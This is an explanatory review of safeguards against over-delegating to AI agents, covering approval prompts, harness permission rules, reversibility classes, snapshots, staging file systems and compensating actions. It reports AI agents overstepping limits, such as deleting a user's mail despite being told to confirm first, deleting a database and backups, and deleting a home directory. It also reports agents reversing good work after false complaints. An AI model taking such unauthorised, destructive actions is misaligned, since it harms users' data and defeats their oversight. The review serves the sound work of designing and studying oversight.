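# Friction, checkpoints and reversible design as safeguards against over-delegating to AI agents

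## What over-delegation is and how a safeguard is judged

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task by calling tools such as email, files, a browser or payments. If a chatbot writes a bad reply, the user only has a bad draft, but an agent with access to the mail account can send it. People now give agents errands, office work and large programming jobs, usually in a sentence or two that leaves out most of the details. Some of these tasks are beyond the agent, and some of the resulting mistakes are very hard to undo. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 2026 case in which a coding agent deleted a start-up's live database and its backups. Designers have responded with measures that slow things down, stop the agent for a check, or make its actions easier to reverse. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some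 stop fewer mistakes than one would expect.

### From a request to an action

The model inside an agent only produces text, and a program around it, often called a harness, carries out the actions. If someone asks an agent to tidy an inbox, the harness sends the model this request along with its general instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. The model replies with ordinary text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as "delete" and the identifiers of forty messages. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then produces its next reply. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes this cycle, which ends when the model replies without a tool call. A quick question may take two or three rounds, and a complex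 job may take dozens of calls.

Ordinary software can intervene after the model proposes a call and before anything happens to the inbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each proposed call in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions. The developer's custom code runs first and can refuse the call. Rules that forbid a kind of action come next, followed by rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, and rules that allow an action in advance. If the call is still undecided, it goes to the developer's own function, which can prompt the user. Because of this order, a forbidding rule holds even in the mode that skips prompts, and a call that an earlier step has approved never reaches the user. If a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could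 not proceed.

A checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person or an automated check lets it continue. It differs from an instruction such as "Ask me before you delete anything", which is text in the conversation and works only if the model follows it. In a long session, the harness may also replace older messages with a summary to save space, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. A rule in the harness is outside the conversation, so it applies to every call, however long the session.

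### Over-delegation and overreach

Over-delegation occurs when a user gives an agent a task, or a degree of freedom, that the user cannot rely on it to handle. Overreach occurs when an agent acts outside what the user authorised, whether or not harm follows. The inbox example shows how one can occur without the other.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user called Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent produces a list, but it has also archived some threads and deleted a few messages without being told to. The deleted messages were promotions, so Emily lost nothing important, but the agent still overreached because she had asked only for advice. In the paper's benchmark of such cases, agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. If Emily had instead told the agent to delete whatever looked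 unimportant, and it had deleted a letter about her lease that resembled an advertisement, it would have acted within its authority. The error would have been over-delegation, because she had given that authority to a system that could not reliably tell a letter about a lease from an advertisement.

A single episode can involve both overreach and over-delegation. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, then used it on her real one. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her mail anyway. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. The deletions were overreach because she had told the agent to ask first. Moving it to the real inbox, which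 she called a "rookie mistake", was over-delegation because that inbox was too large for the guardrail that had worked in the trial.

The same task can be sensible for one person to delegate to an agent and over-delegation for another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) states the general standard that trust should match the true capabilities of whoever receives the task. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add the user's ability to check. In their model, a delegated job succeeds if the AI gets it right, or if the worker notices the AI's error and then does the job properly. In one of their illustrations, the AI has a 65% chance of success and the worker has a 75% chance. Delegating without checking then lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. With checking, the chance is 0.65 + 0.35 × c × 0.75, where c is the share of errors that the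 worker notices, and c has to reach about 38% before delegating does as well as working alone.

Research on agents' misbehaviour tends to record overreach more readily than users' decisions to delegate unsuitable jobs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of failures from 163,487 Reddit posts about agent use. The taxonomy includes agents that act outside the task (498 of 6,623 reported failures), take consequential steps without asking (276) or ask needlessly (81). It leaves out incapacity, such as failing to solve a coding problem. That is reasonable in a study of agents' conduct, but it excludes many of the cases in which a user gave an agent a job it was never fit for. The counts also come from people who chose to complain, and the paper does not treat them as a measure of how common each failure is.

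Users mind overreach even when the work turns out well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 university students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. The students consistently felt regret when the agent acted without showing a preview, including when they rated the output a success.

### The safeguards and their outcomes

Safeguards can act before, during or after a task. Before the handover, a warning can tell the user that the task does not suit the agent, and the user can choose an autonomy level, which sets the decisions the agent may make alone. Standing rules set in advance whether a kind of action is allowed, forbidden or requires approval, and a cautious user can start with narrow permissions and widen them as the agent proves reliable. During the task, the harness can stop at a checkpoint, where either an automated check decides whether to proceed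 or a person answers an approval prompt, a yes-or-no question about one proposed action. Designers can add friction here, a deliberate delay, effort or question, so that the person thinks before answering. After the action, a rollback returns files or data to a saved earlier point, and where that is impossible, a refund or a correction may still remedy the effects.

Five outcomes show whether a safeguard is worth having. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a checkpoint stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a catch rate for approval prompts from a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate means little without the false block rate,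 the share of harmless actions that the checkpoint stops, because a checkpoint that blocked everything would catch every harmful action.

User time is the third outcome. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) distinguishes the interruption an agent's question causes, which begins as soon as the notice arrives, from the time the user spends answering. The question also delays the waiting task. The fourth outcome is finished work, which already gets plenty of attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain that developers measure success largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the user's place, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference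 may be due to the kind of developer who adopts the mode.

The catch rate is supposed to predict harm in real use, which is much harder to observe. Anthropic used a model to re-grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary work goes wrong. Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode.

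*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives a reason not to judge a safeguard by how actively people review or how confident they feel, even though these measures are easier to use. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied substantially.

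Most studies of safeguards measure how many of the bad actions an agent has proposed or taken are caught by a person or a program. Few measure whether people hand over fewer unsuitable tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight is mostly either conceptual argument or controlled studies that use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) notes that researchers have studied trust and reactions to AI advice far more than the moment when a user transfers control.

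The studies that do examine the decision to delegate use settings somewhat removed from working with an agent that has tools. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measures this decision across three tasks with fixed levels of AI accuracy, but participants can only rely on the AI's output or act independently. Chiatti and colleagues asked 56 participants, after each of seven questions about videos, what they would do with a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and verify its output in 58.7% of cases, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in about 12%. These were stated intentions, and participants did not face the consequences of acting on them. In an exploratory result, participants who saw an editable graph of what the AI had represented in the video, an aid to inspection, leaned more towards delegation. If that pattern holds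 for agents, a safeguard could catch more bad actions while also encouraging people to hand over tasks they should have kept, and a catch rate would measure only the first effect.

### When a check pays for itself

The outcomes pull against one another, so a designer needs some way to put them on one scale. For a single checkpoint, a break-even rule does this:

value of the check = p × d × L − k − (1 − p) × b × V

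Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d is the catch rate, and L is the loss avoided when the check catches a wrong action. The cost of the check, k, applies to every action, good or bad. The last term covers good actions, which occur with probability 1 − p. The check wrongly stops a share b of them (the false block rate), and V is the value lost each time.

In this example, an approval prompt covers an action that is wrong one time in a hundred. The user catches 14% of wrong actions, close to what Anthropic's testers managed, and never refuses a good one, so b = 0. Each check takes half a minute, which costs 50 cents if the user's time is worth 60 dollars an hour. If a wrong action would cost 2,000 dollars, the prompt saves 0.01 × 0.14 × 2,000 = 2.80 dollars on average, or 2.30 dollars after the cost of the check. If the user can undo the action and a mistake costs only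 10 dollars to put right, the average saving falls to 1.4 cents, and the prompt loses almost 49 cents each time it appears. The prompt breaks even when a wrong action would cost 0.50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.14), or about 357 dollars.

In the 10-dollar case, the prompt would lose money even if the user caught every bad action, because it would save 10 cents and cost 50. False blocks could also make the check in the 2,000-dollar case a net loss. If it stopped one good action in ten, and each was worth 25 dollars, the false blocks would cost 2.48 dollars and bring the check's net value slightly below zero. In practice, V is often less than the full value of the action, because an agent may find another way to achieve the same result after a refusal.

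Classic mixed-initiative interfaces, programs that share control with their users, already compared the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing (*Proactive Service Agents*, 2026). *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation. It multiplies the estimated chance of failure by its consequence and by the share of failures that a check removes, then weighs the result against the check's cost. The formula has no term for good actions lost. In the paper's simulation, when checks were allocated by chance of failure alone, 14.75% of task runs included at least one seriously harmful action. Ranking by chance times consequence cut this to 5.82% with the same amount of computing, but it sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 6.9% and completed slightly fewer tasks.

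Those results rest on assumed values for how well each check works, including a generous assumption that human approval removes 96% of failures. At that catch rate, the break-even loss in the example above would be about 52 dollars instead of 357. A designer who believes the 96% figure will add approval prompts to many actions where the prompts cost more than they save.

The rule also ignores how approval prompts affect one another. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which a user's attention declines as they answer many prompts that are nearly all harmless. A prompt on a 10-dollar action therefore has a drawback beyond its 50-cent cost, since it uses up some of the attention the user needs for the prompt on the 2,000-dollar action.

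L also depends on whose loss is counted. Huang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational worker may skip checks the employer would want, because the worker considers only their own share of the damage. In the example, an employee who expects to bear 200 of the 2,000 dollars gains 28 cents from a check that takes 50 cents' worth of effort, and so approves without looking. Better training in spotting errors may not be enough to change that, but a smaller L helps both employer and employee.

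## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Mistakes do the least harm when someone can undo them, so a designer might let an agent act alone on reversible actions and keep checkpoints for the rest. Permissions do not separate the two kinds of action. A user who connects an agent to a mail account usually lets it archive, delete and send messages. The user can return an archived message to the inbox with a click, but a deleted one may be lost for good when the trash empties, and a sent one is already in someone else's inbox. Even a single permission can cover both kinds. An agent with write access to a folder can add a file, which anyone can remove, or save over the only copy of an old one.

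### Restoring and compensating

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. Whoever made the change must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of edits to a shared spreadsheet may meet only the first condition. It shows what a cell used to contain, but the agent may lack permission to change it back, and a supplier may already have filled an order based on the wrong figure.

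An action is reversible if someone with the authority to do so can fully restore the earlier state. An action is compensable if it leaves a permanent change but someone can make up for its effects at a known, accepted cost, such as a refund. The permanent change can be tiny. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, a tool created a table that numbers its rows automatically, and deleting the table left an empty internal table behind. Almost any user would accept that leftover, but the deletion had not fully restored the database.

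*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel simultaneously, which puts it over budget. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so it can't recover the 900 euros. Both booking tools did what the agent asked, so checking whether each call succeeded would not have caught the problem.

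### Five classes of action

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface in which programs called servers offer tools to the application running the agent. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and, with AI assistance, gave each tool a draft class from R0 to R4.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy | Share of tools |
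|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act alone | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Saving a change to a code project's local version history | Act, then notify the user | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | 3.4% |
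| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask each time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Sending content to outsiders | Never act alone | 21.5% |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, credentials and service availability. If an action has several effects, the worst one sets its class. A user can still authorise an R4 action, but the agent may not decide on it alone.

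A call's class can depend on its inputs, known as arguments. Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and rules then lower the class for particular arguments. For example, a file-editing tool may have a preview mode that displays a change without making it. Calls in that mode are harmless, so a rule can lower their class. If the argument that selects the mode is missing or malformed, the call keeps the stricter class.

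These rules have to check that a call has a safe form, because the absence of an obviously dangerous word is weak evidence that the call is safe. A database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still run a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi's AI assistant made a similar mistake when it suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page, because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

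The registry has 58 such rules, covering 40 tools, and the software applied them as expected in all 738 checks. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks confirm that the software follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

### Unknown tools

A tool that is missing from the registry starts in R4 unless trusted labels from its developer support another class. Treating a harmless tool as irreversible gives the user an unnecessary prompt, which is much less serious than the data loss that could result from treating a destructive tool as harmless.

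MCP has four standard safety labels, which let a developer mark whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the cautious defaults treat an unlabelled tool as one that makes destructive changes and reaches outside systems. Applications must treat the labels as unreliable unless they trust the server.

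Many tools have no safety labels, so the default for unlabelled tools matters a great deal. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and got 195 to start. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% had no safety labels. Trofimov and Novikov found a much lower share, 26.0%, among 98,291 tools on remote servers, but a single publisher supplied 45% of those tools and labelled every one. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share was 47.2%.

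Requiring approval for every tool not labelled as safe would catch far more destructive calls, but it would also prompt users about many more tools that are not destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents. Under the applications' default settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. That figure would fall to 5.4% if every application prompted unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that are labelled as safe, so a stricter default for unlabelled tools would not catch them. For tools that an automated scan had flagged as risky but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

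### What an outsider has seen

Backups cannot undo a disclosure once an outsider has read it. If an agent emails a salary list to the wrong client and the client reads it, they will still know the figures after the email is deleted. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. An organisation that uses their system can lower the class of other actions when it has good backups, but not the class of disclosures.

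People may also act on what they have read. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends an offer to a supplier and later withdraws it, but the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier has already done in response. The only dependable remedy is to control when the supplier sees the offer, for instance by holding it until the decision is final. This is not always possible, because an agent that negotiates for a user has to send an offer to find out how the other side will respond.

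Actions that trigger incidental notices are harder to classify. Suppose an agent edits a task in a project tracker and the tracker emails everyone involved. Waghmare and Sufi would classify this action by how easily someone can restore the task and disregard the email. A reviewer who counts the email as disclosure could put the same action in R4.

### Other ways to grade reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. The paper calls an action idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, as reading a file does. (In computing, the word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect, which is also true of many deletions.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can undo by deleting it. Compensable actions include booking a ticket that the user can cancel for a fee, and irreversible ones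 include a settled payment.

They also class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would call an email to an outsider irreversible. A correction may well leave the user with an acceptable outcome, but the recipient has still read the original, and the two schemes weight these facts differently.

Zhai and colleagues also give a whole task a reversibility ratio:

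reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

If nine of a task's twelve tools are idempotent or reversible, the task has a ratio of 0.75. A designer can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, but it doesn't reflect how often or for what purpose the agent uses each tool. A shopping task with nine tools for searching and one for paying has a ratio of 0.9, even though the payment is the step most likely to cause trouble.

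To test whether the ratio matters, Zhai and colleagues had users' requests change partway through simulated tasks such as planning an event. Their method goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, compensates for it, and continues from there. It wasted 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were about equally good. When every tool was idempotent or reversible, a language model judge scored the results 3.70 out of 5. The score was 3.06 when 75% of the tools were idempotent or reversible, 2.84 at 50% and 2.92 at 25%. Most of the drop came with the first few tools that the agent could not exactly undo. Some of it had other causes, because the score of an agent that knew about the change from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, across the same range.

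*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action's reversibility from 0 to 1 instead of sorting actions into classes. An expert records which tools can undo or compensate for which others, and gives each entry a confidence weight w. An action with an exact inverse scores w. If the inverse works only under some condition, the action scores w while the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensable action scores w × (1 − loss), where loss represents costs such as a cancellation fee. Actions that use up something irreplaceable, or that have effects outside the system, score 0.

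Suppose the expert gives a weight of 0.95 to the entry for cancelling a booking and sets the loss at 0.10. The booking then scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, which is above POLAR's cutoff of 0.80, so the agent may proceed. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76, and POLAR would block the call. A sequence of actions takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces the whole sequence's score to zero.

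Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models, most of them small, on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward, a measure of whether the agent did the job correctly, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. Five of the six did worse on the retail tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges. These are ordinary customer requests, but they score 0 because they have effects outside the system.

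The airline gains may not come from judging reversibility at all. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed the entries that let POLAR find a way to undo an airline action, and POLAR then refused almost every change. Reward rose by 0.087 with this crude version and by 0.080 with the full one. An agent that often makes wrong changes can apparently benefit from making fewer changes.

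### Why the middle classes are hard

The standard MCP labels are a poor substitute for a registry. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the result differed from the registry for 118 (24.5%). The labels gave a stricter class for 85 tools and a laxer one for 33. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask first. Using the labels would have removed the prompt for 20 of these and added one for 41. None of the 13 compensable tools in the comparison matched the registry, because no MCP label covers compensation.

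The registry's own classes are also open to doubt. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were laxer. The match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because one co-author working from AI suggestions is not an independent check. It also doesn't estimate the rate for the whole registry, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool.

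The review's ratings matched the registry's for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in between. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, only one stayed in R1 after the review. People apparently find it much easier to agree that a tool changes nothing or that its effects are permanent than to agree on how good a repair has to be and who must be able to make it.

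Actions are hard to sort partly because whether they can be undone depends on circumstances that a tool's name does not reveal. In Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

### The number of prompts

The middle classes matter because sorting could save the user time there. The simplest alternative is a read/write rule, which lets the agent read freely and prompts the user before any change. Sorting by reversibility can improve on this only by letting some changes through without a prompt. In the registry, 203 of the 536 tools change something, and only 31 of these are in R1. A system that prompts for everything from R2 upwards still prompts for the other 172, or 85%. If the stricter review is right, it prompts for nearly all 203.

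Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where each rule would have stopped the agent. In the 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.57 times per run, and the read/write rule would have asked 1,895 times. Their system is more cautious about sending data out after the agent has read something, but this was not the main reason it failed to reduce approval requests. A version that treated web visits as ordinary reading, and so triggered less of that caution, would still have asked 1,891 times.

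At half a minute per prompt, 1.57 prompts take about 47 seconds of the user's time, and the agent may wait longer than that for an answer. Waghmare and Sufi did not measure how many ordinary mistakes either rule would have caught, so the replay shows the burden of the prompts but not their benefit. The runs also came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on benchmark tasks. An agent that mostly edits private files with a full version history would have more R1 actions, so sorting could eliminate more of its prompts.

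Some evidence from a narrower setting suggests that checks on irreversible actions prevent damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents that have done a job correctly and then hear from the user that they got it wrong. The agents often respond by deleting or reversing good work. A safeguard that blocked irreversible calls until the agent cited evidence of a fault or the user confirmed a second time reduced this over-correction by about 72%. A written instruction to find new evidence before undoing verified work reduced it by about 69%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for evidence, whether or not the harness enforces the request.

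### Reversibility and severity

Waghmare and Sufi do not offer their classes as a replacement for judging how serious an action is. Suppose an agent tidying a patient's calendar switches off a daily medication reminder. The patient can restore the reminder exactly, and no outsider has seen the change, so the action belongs in R1. But the patient may miss several doses before noticing. The suggested policy for R1 is to act and then notify the user, which helps only if the patient reads the notice in time.

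At the other extreme, an email thanking a client for a meeting is irreversible but almost always harmless. The R4 policy would require the agent to get approval before sending it. In the earlier break-even example, a prompt was worthwhile only if a mistake would cost at least about $357, and few thank-you notes could do that much damage.

The loss from a wrong action consists of the harm done before anyone notices, the time and money spent on repair, and any damage the repair doesn't fix. Reversibility reduces the lasting damage and often makes repair easier, but it does nothing about harm that has already happened. Sorting actions by severity alone is also inadequate, because an action that looks minor may destroy something the user cannot replace.

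In the replay, prompting only for high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 prompts in the harmless runs, 43% fewer than sorting by reversibility. A designer who used both criteria could let the agent send the thank-you note without asking but have it ask before emailing a signed contract, although both messages are in R4. The agent would also ask before switching off the medication reminder, even though the patient could turn it back on with one tap.

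## Building systems in which an agent's actions can be undone

An agent that overwrites the only copy of a report does permanent damage, but the same action can be undone if the system copied the file first. A designer can therefore reduce the harm from mistakes without making the agent more reliable. The system can save a snapshot before each change, let the agent work on a copy, delay actions that would be permanent, or compensate for earlier actions with new ones.

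### Damage to files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, someone suffered confirmed harm, and the rest describe attacks or weaknesses. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the whole directory.

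Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. A few reports involved both problems.

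Zhong and colleagues also looked at whether recovery was possible in the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where they could tell, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. The unrecoverable share is probably lower in ordinary use, because people are less likely to post about a file they restored in a few seconds.

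### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy that the system saves before the agent makes a change, so that a rollback can restore it. Many programmers already use Git, a version-control system that records a project's history, for this purpose. But Git protects only the files it tracks, and 42% of the harm Zhong and colleagues studied reached beyond the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. A snapshot of the whole disk covers more, but rolling it back may also discard unrelated work the user has done since.

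The system needs to keep older snapshots as well as the latest one, because people often discover a mistake only after recent snapshots already contain it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

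Undoing an agent's work means restoring its conversation as well as its files, because otherwise the conversation would still describe work that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both together each time the model makes a decision. An agent that is stuck can request a list of saved points, choose one and write a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the files, cuts the conversation back to the same point and adds the note. It takes the earlier replies and tool results from a log, so it doesn't rerun the commands.

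In one test of AgentRewind, an agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. When the agent carried on from there, it made new malformed files that didn't match the originals. When it started from scratch, it got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the job.

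AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting again with notes from earlier attempts, a much simpler method, raised it to 78.0%, which is more than half of the gain. Zhuang and colleagues also resumed 50 failed runs, each from the same failed state. Agents that could go back completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue.

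A partial rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but left the files as they were, the success rate fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% for agents that never rolled back. The rate was 51.2% without the note, probably because agents repeated approaches that had already failed.

An automatic evaluator also helped these agents by describing the first unmet requirement each time they submitted their work. Most users don't provide such feedback, and without it an agent may not realise that it has anything to undo. The results measure only finished work, and Zhuang and colleagues don't report how much extra time or disk space AgentRewind needs.

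### Working on a copy

With staging, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the real files only when the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does this. When the agent opens a file to edit it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the edits there. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. To the agent, every change appears to have happened, but it cannot commit the changes itself. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and commits or discards the changes.

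YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can reverse a mistake during the task. Once the agent has read a password, staging cannot undo that, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before the agent opens sensitive locations. The user can save the answer as a standing rule for that location.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code asked the user for guidance in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent regarded as normal for a deployment.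 The real files were still intact because YoloFS was holding the changes until the user decided whether to keep them.

The projects in this test had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. A real task may change hundreds of files. No users took part, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have rejected the damaging changes in those three tasks.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and it needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. A script answered the prompts, and the averages exclude the final review. Staging therefore replaces some interruptions with one larger decision at the end. If the user accepts the whole batch without reviewing it, staging does not protect against mistakes the agent missed.

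YoloFS added little computing time. Its read and write speeds stayed within about 2% of an ordinary file system's. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds. Disk use depends on what the agent edits, because each edited file needs a second copy, plus another for each later snapshot in which it changes again.

### Delay and soft deletion

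A system can also wait before carrying out a permanent action. Soft deletion hides a deleted item from normal view but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a typical version, in which deleted items stay in a trash folder for 30 days. With delayed sending, the harness could similarly hold an agent's emails for ten minutes so the user can cancel them.

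The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately and 10% noticed later. The rest were unaware of it, mostly because their data was stolen silently. A 48-hour window would be enough for most mistakes that users notice at once, but if an agent deletes something on Friday evening, the window closes on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone is back at work. A longer window requires more storage. For messages, it also slows the conversation. A ten-minute delay is harmless for a newsletter but could be a nuisance in a negotiation.

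Soft deletion also fails if the agent can skip the waiting period. Roboflow's users can empty the trash immediately, which is useful for a person who needs to remove something for good, but an agent with the same permission could make its mistake permanent.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

Snapshots are of little use when a task involves several outside services, because the user cannot restore another company's records. The designer can instead pair each step with an action that compensates for it. The harness records each completed step, and if the task fails, it runs their compensating actions in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent that opens a customer account and then adds a subscription, for example, may have to cancel the subscription before it can close the account.

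Database designers call a sequence of this kind a saga, and researchers have applied the idea to AI agents. Waghmare and Sufi cite SagaLLM, which uses compensation in multi-agent plans. Zhong and colleagues cite STRATUS, a multi-agent system for keeping cloud services reliable, as an example of transactional execution, in which a system treats several steps as a unit that it can either complete or undo.

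Compensation can fail, for instance when a refund does not go through. The record of completed steps must survive a crash so that the harness, or a person, can finish the job. Leaving the least reversible step until last also helps. In the earlier example of the 1,500-euro trip, an agent that reserved the hotel first could have found that the trip was over budget before it paid for the non-refundable flight.

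### When a colleague has changed the same file

Suppose a report has two paragraphs. An agent rewrites the first, a colleague adds a third, and the user then decides to undo the agent's edit. The snapshot from before the edit contains only the original two paragraphs, so restoring it erases the colleague's work. This happened in all four versions of the file that Waghmare and Sufi tested. A test that only compared the restored file with the snapshot would have counted all four as perfect recoveries.

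A three-way merge can avoid the loss. It uses the file as it was before the agent's edit, as it was just after the edit, and as it is now:

| Version | First paragraph | Second paragraph | Third paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's edit | Original | Original | None |
| After the agent's edit | Agent's | Original | None |
| Now | Agent's | Original | Colleague's |
| After the merge | Original | Original | Colleague's |

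The difference between the first two versions is the agent's work, and the difference between the second and the current version is the colleague's. The software reverses the agent's change and keeps the colleague's. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this worked in all four files when the colleague had added a separate paragraph. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the merge software didn't change the file because it couldn't safely separate the two edits. A person then has to decide what the line should say.

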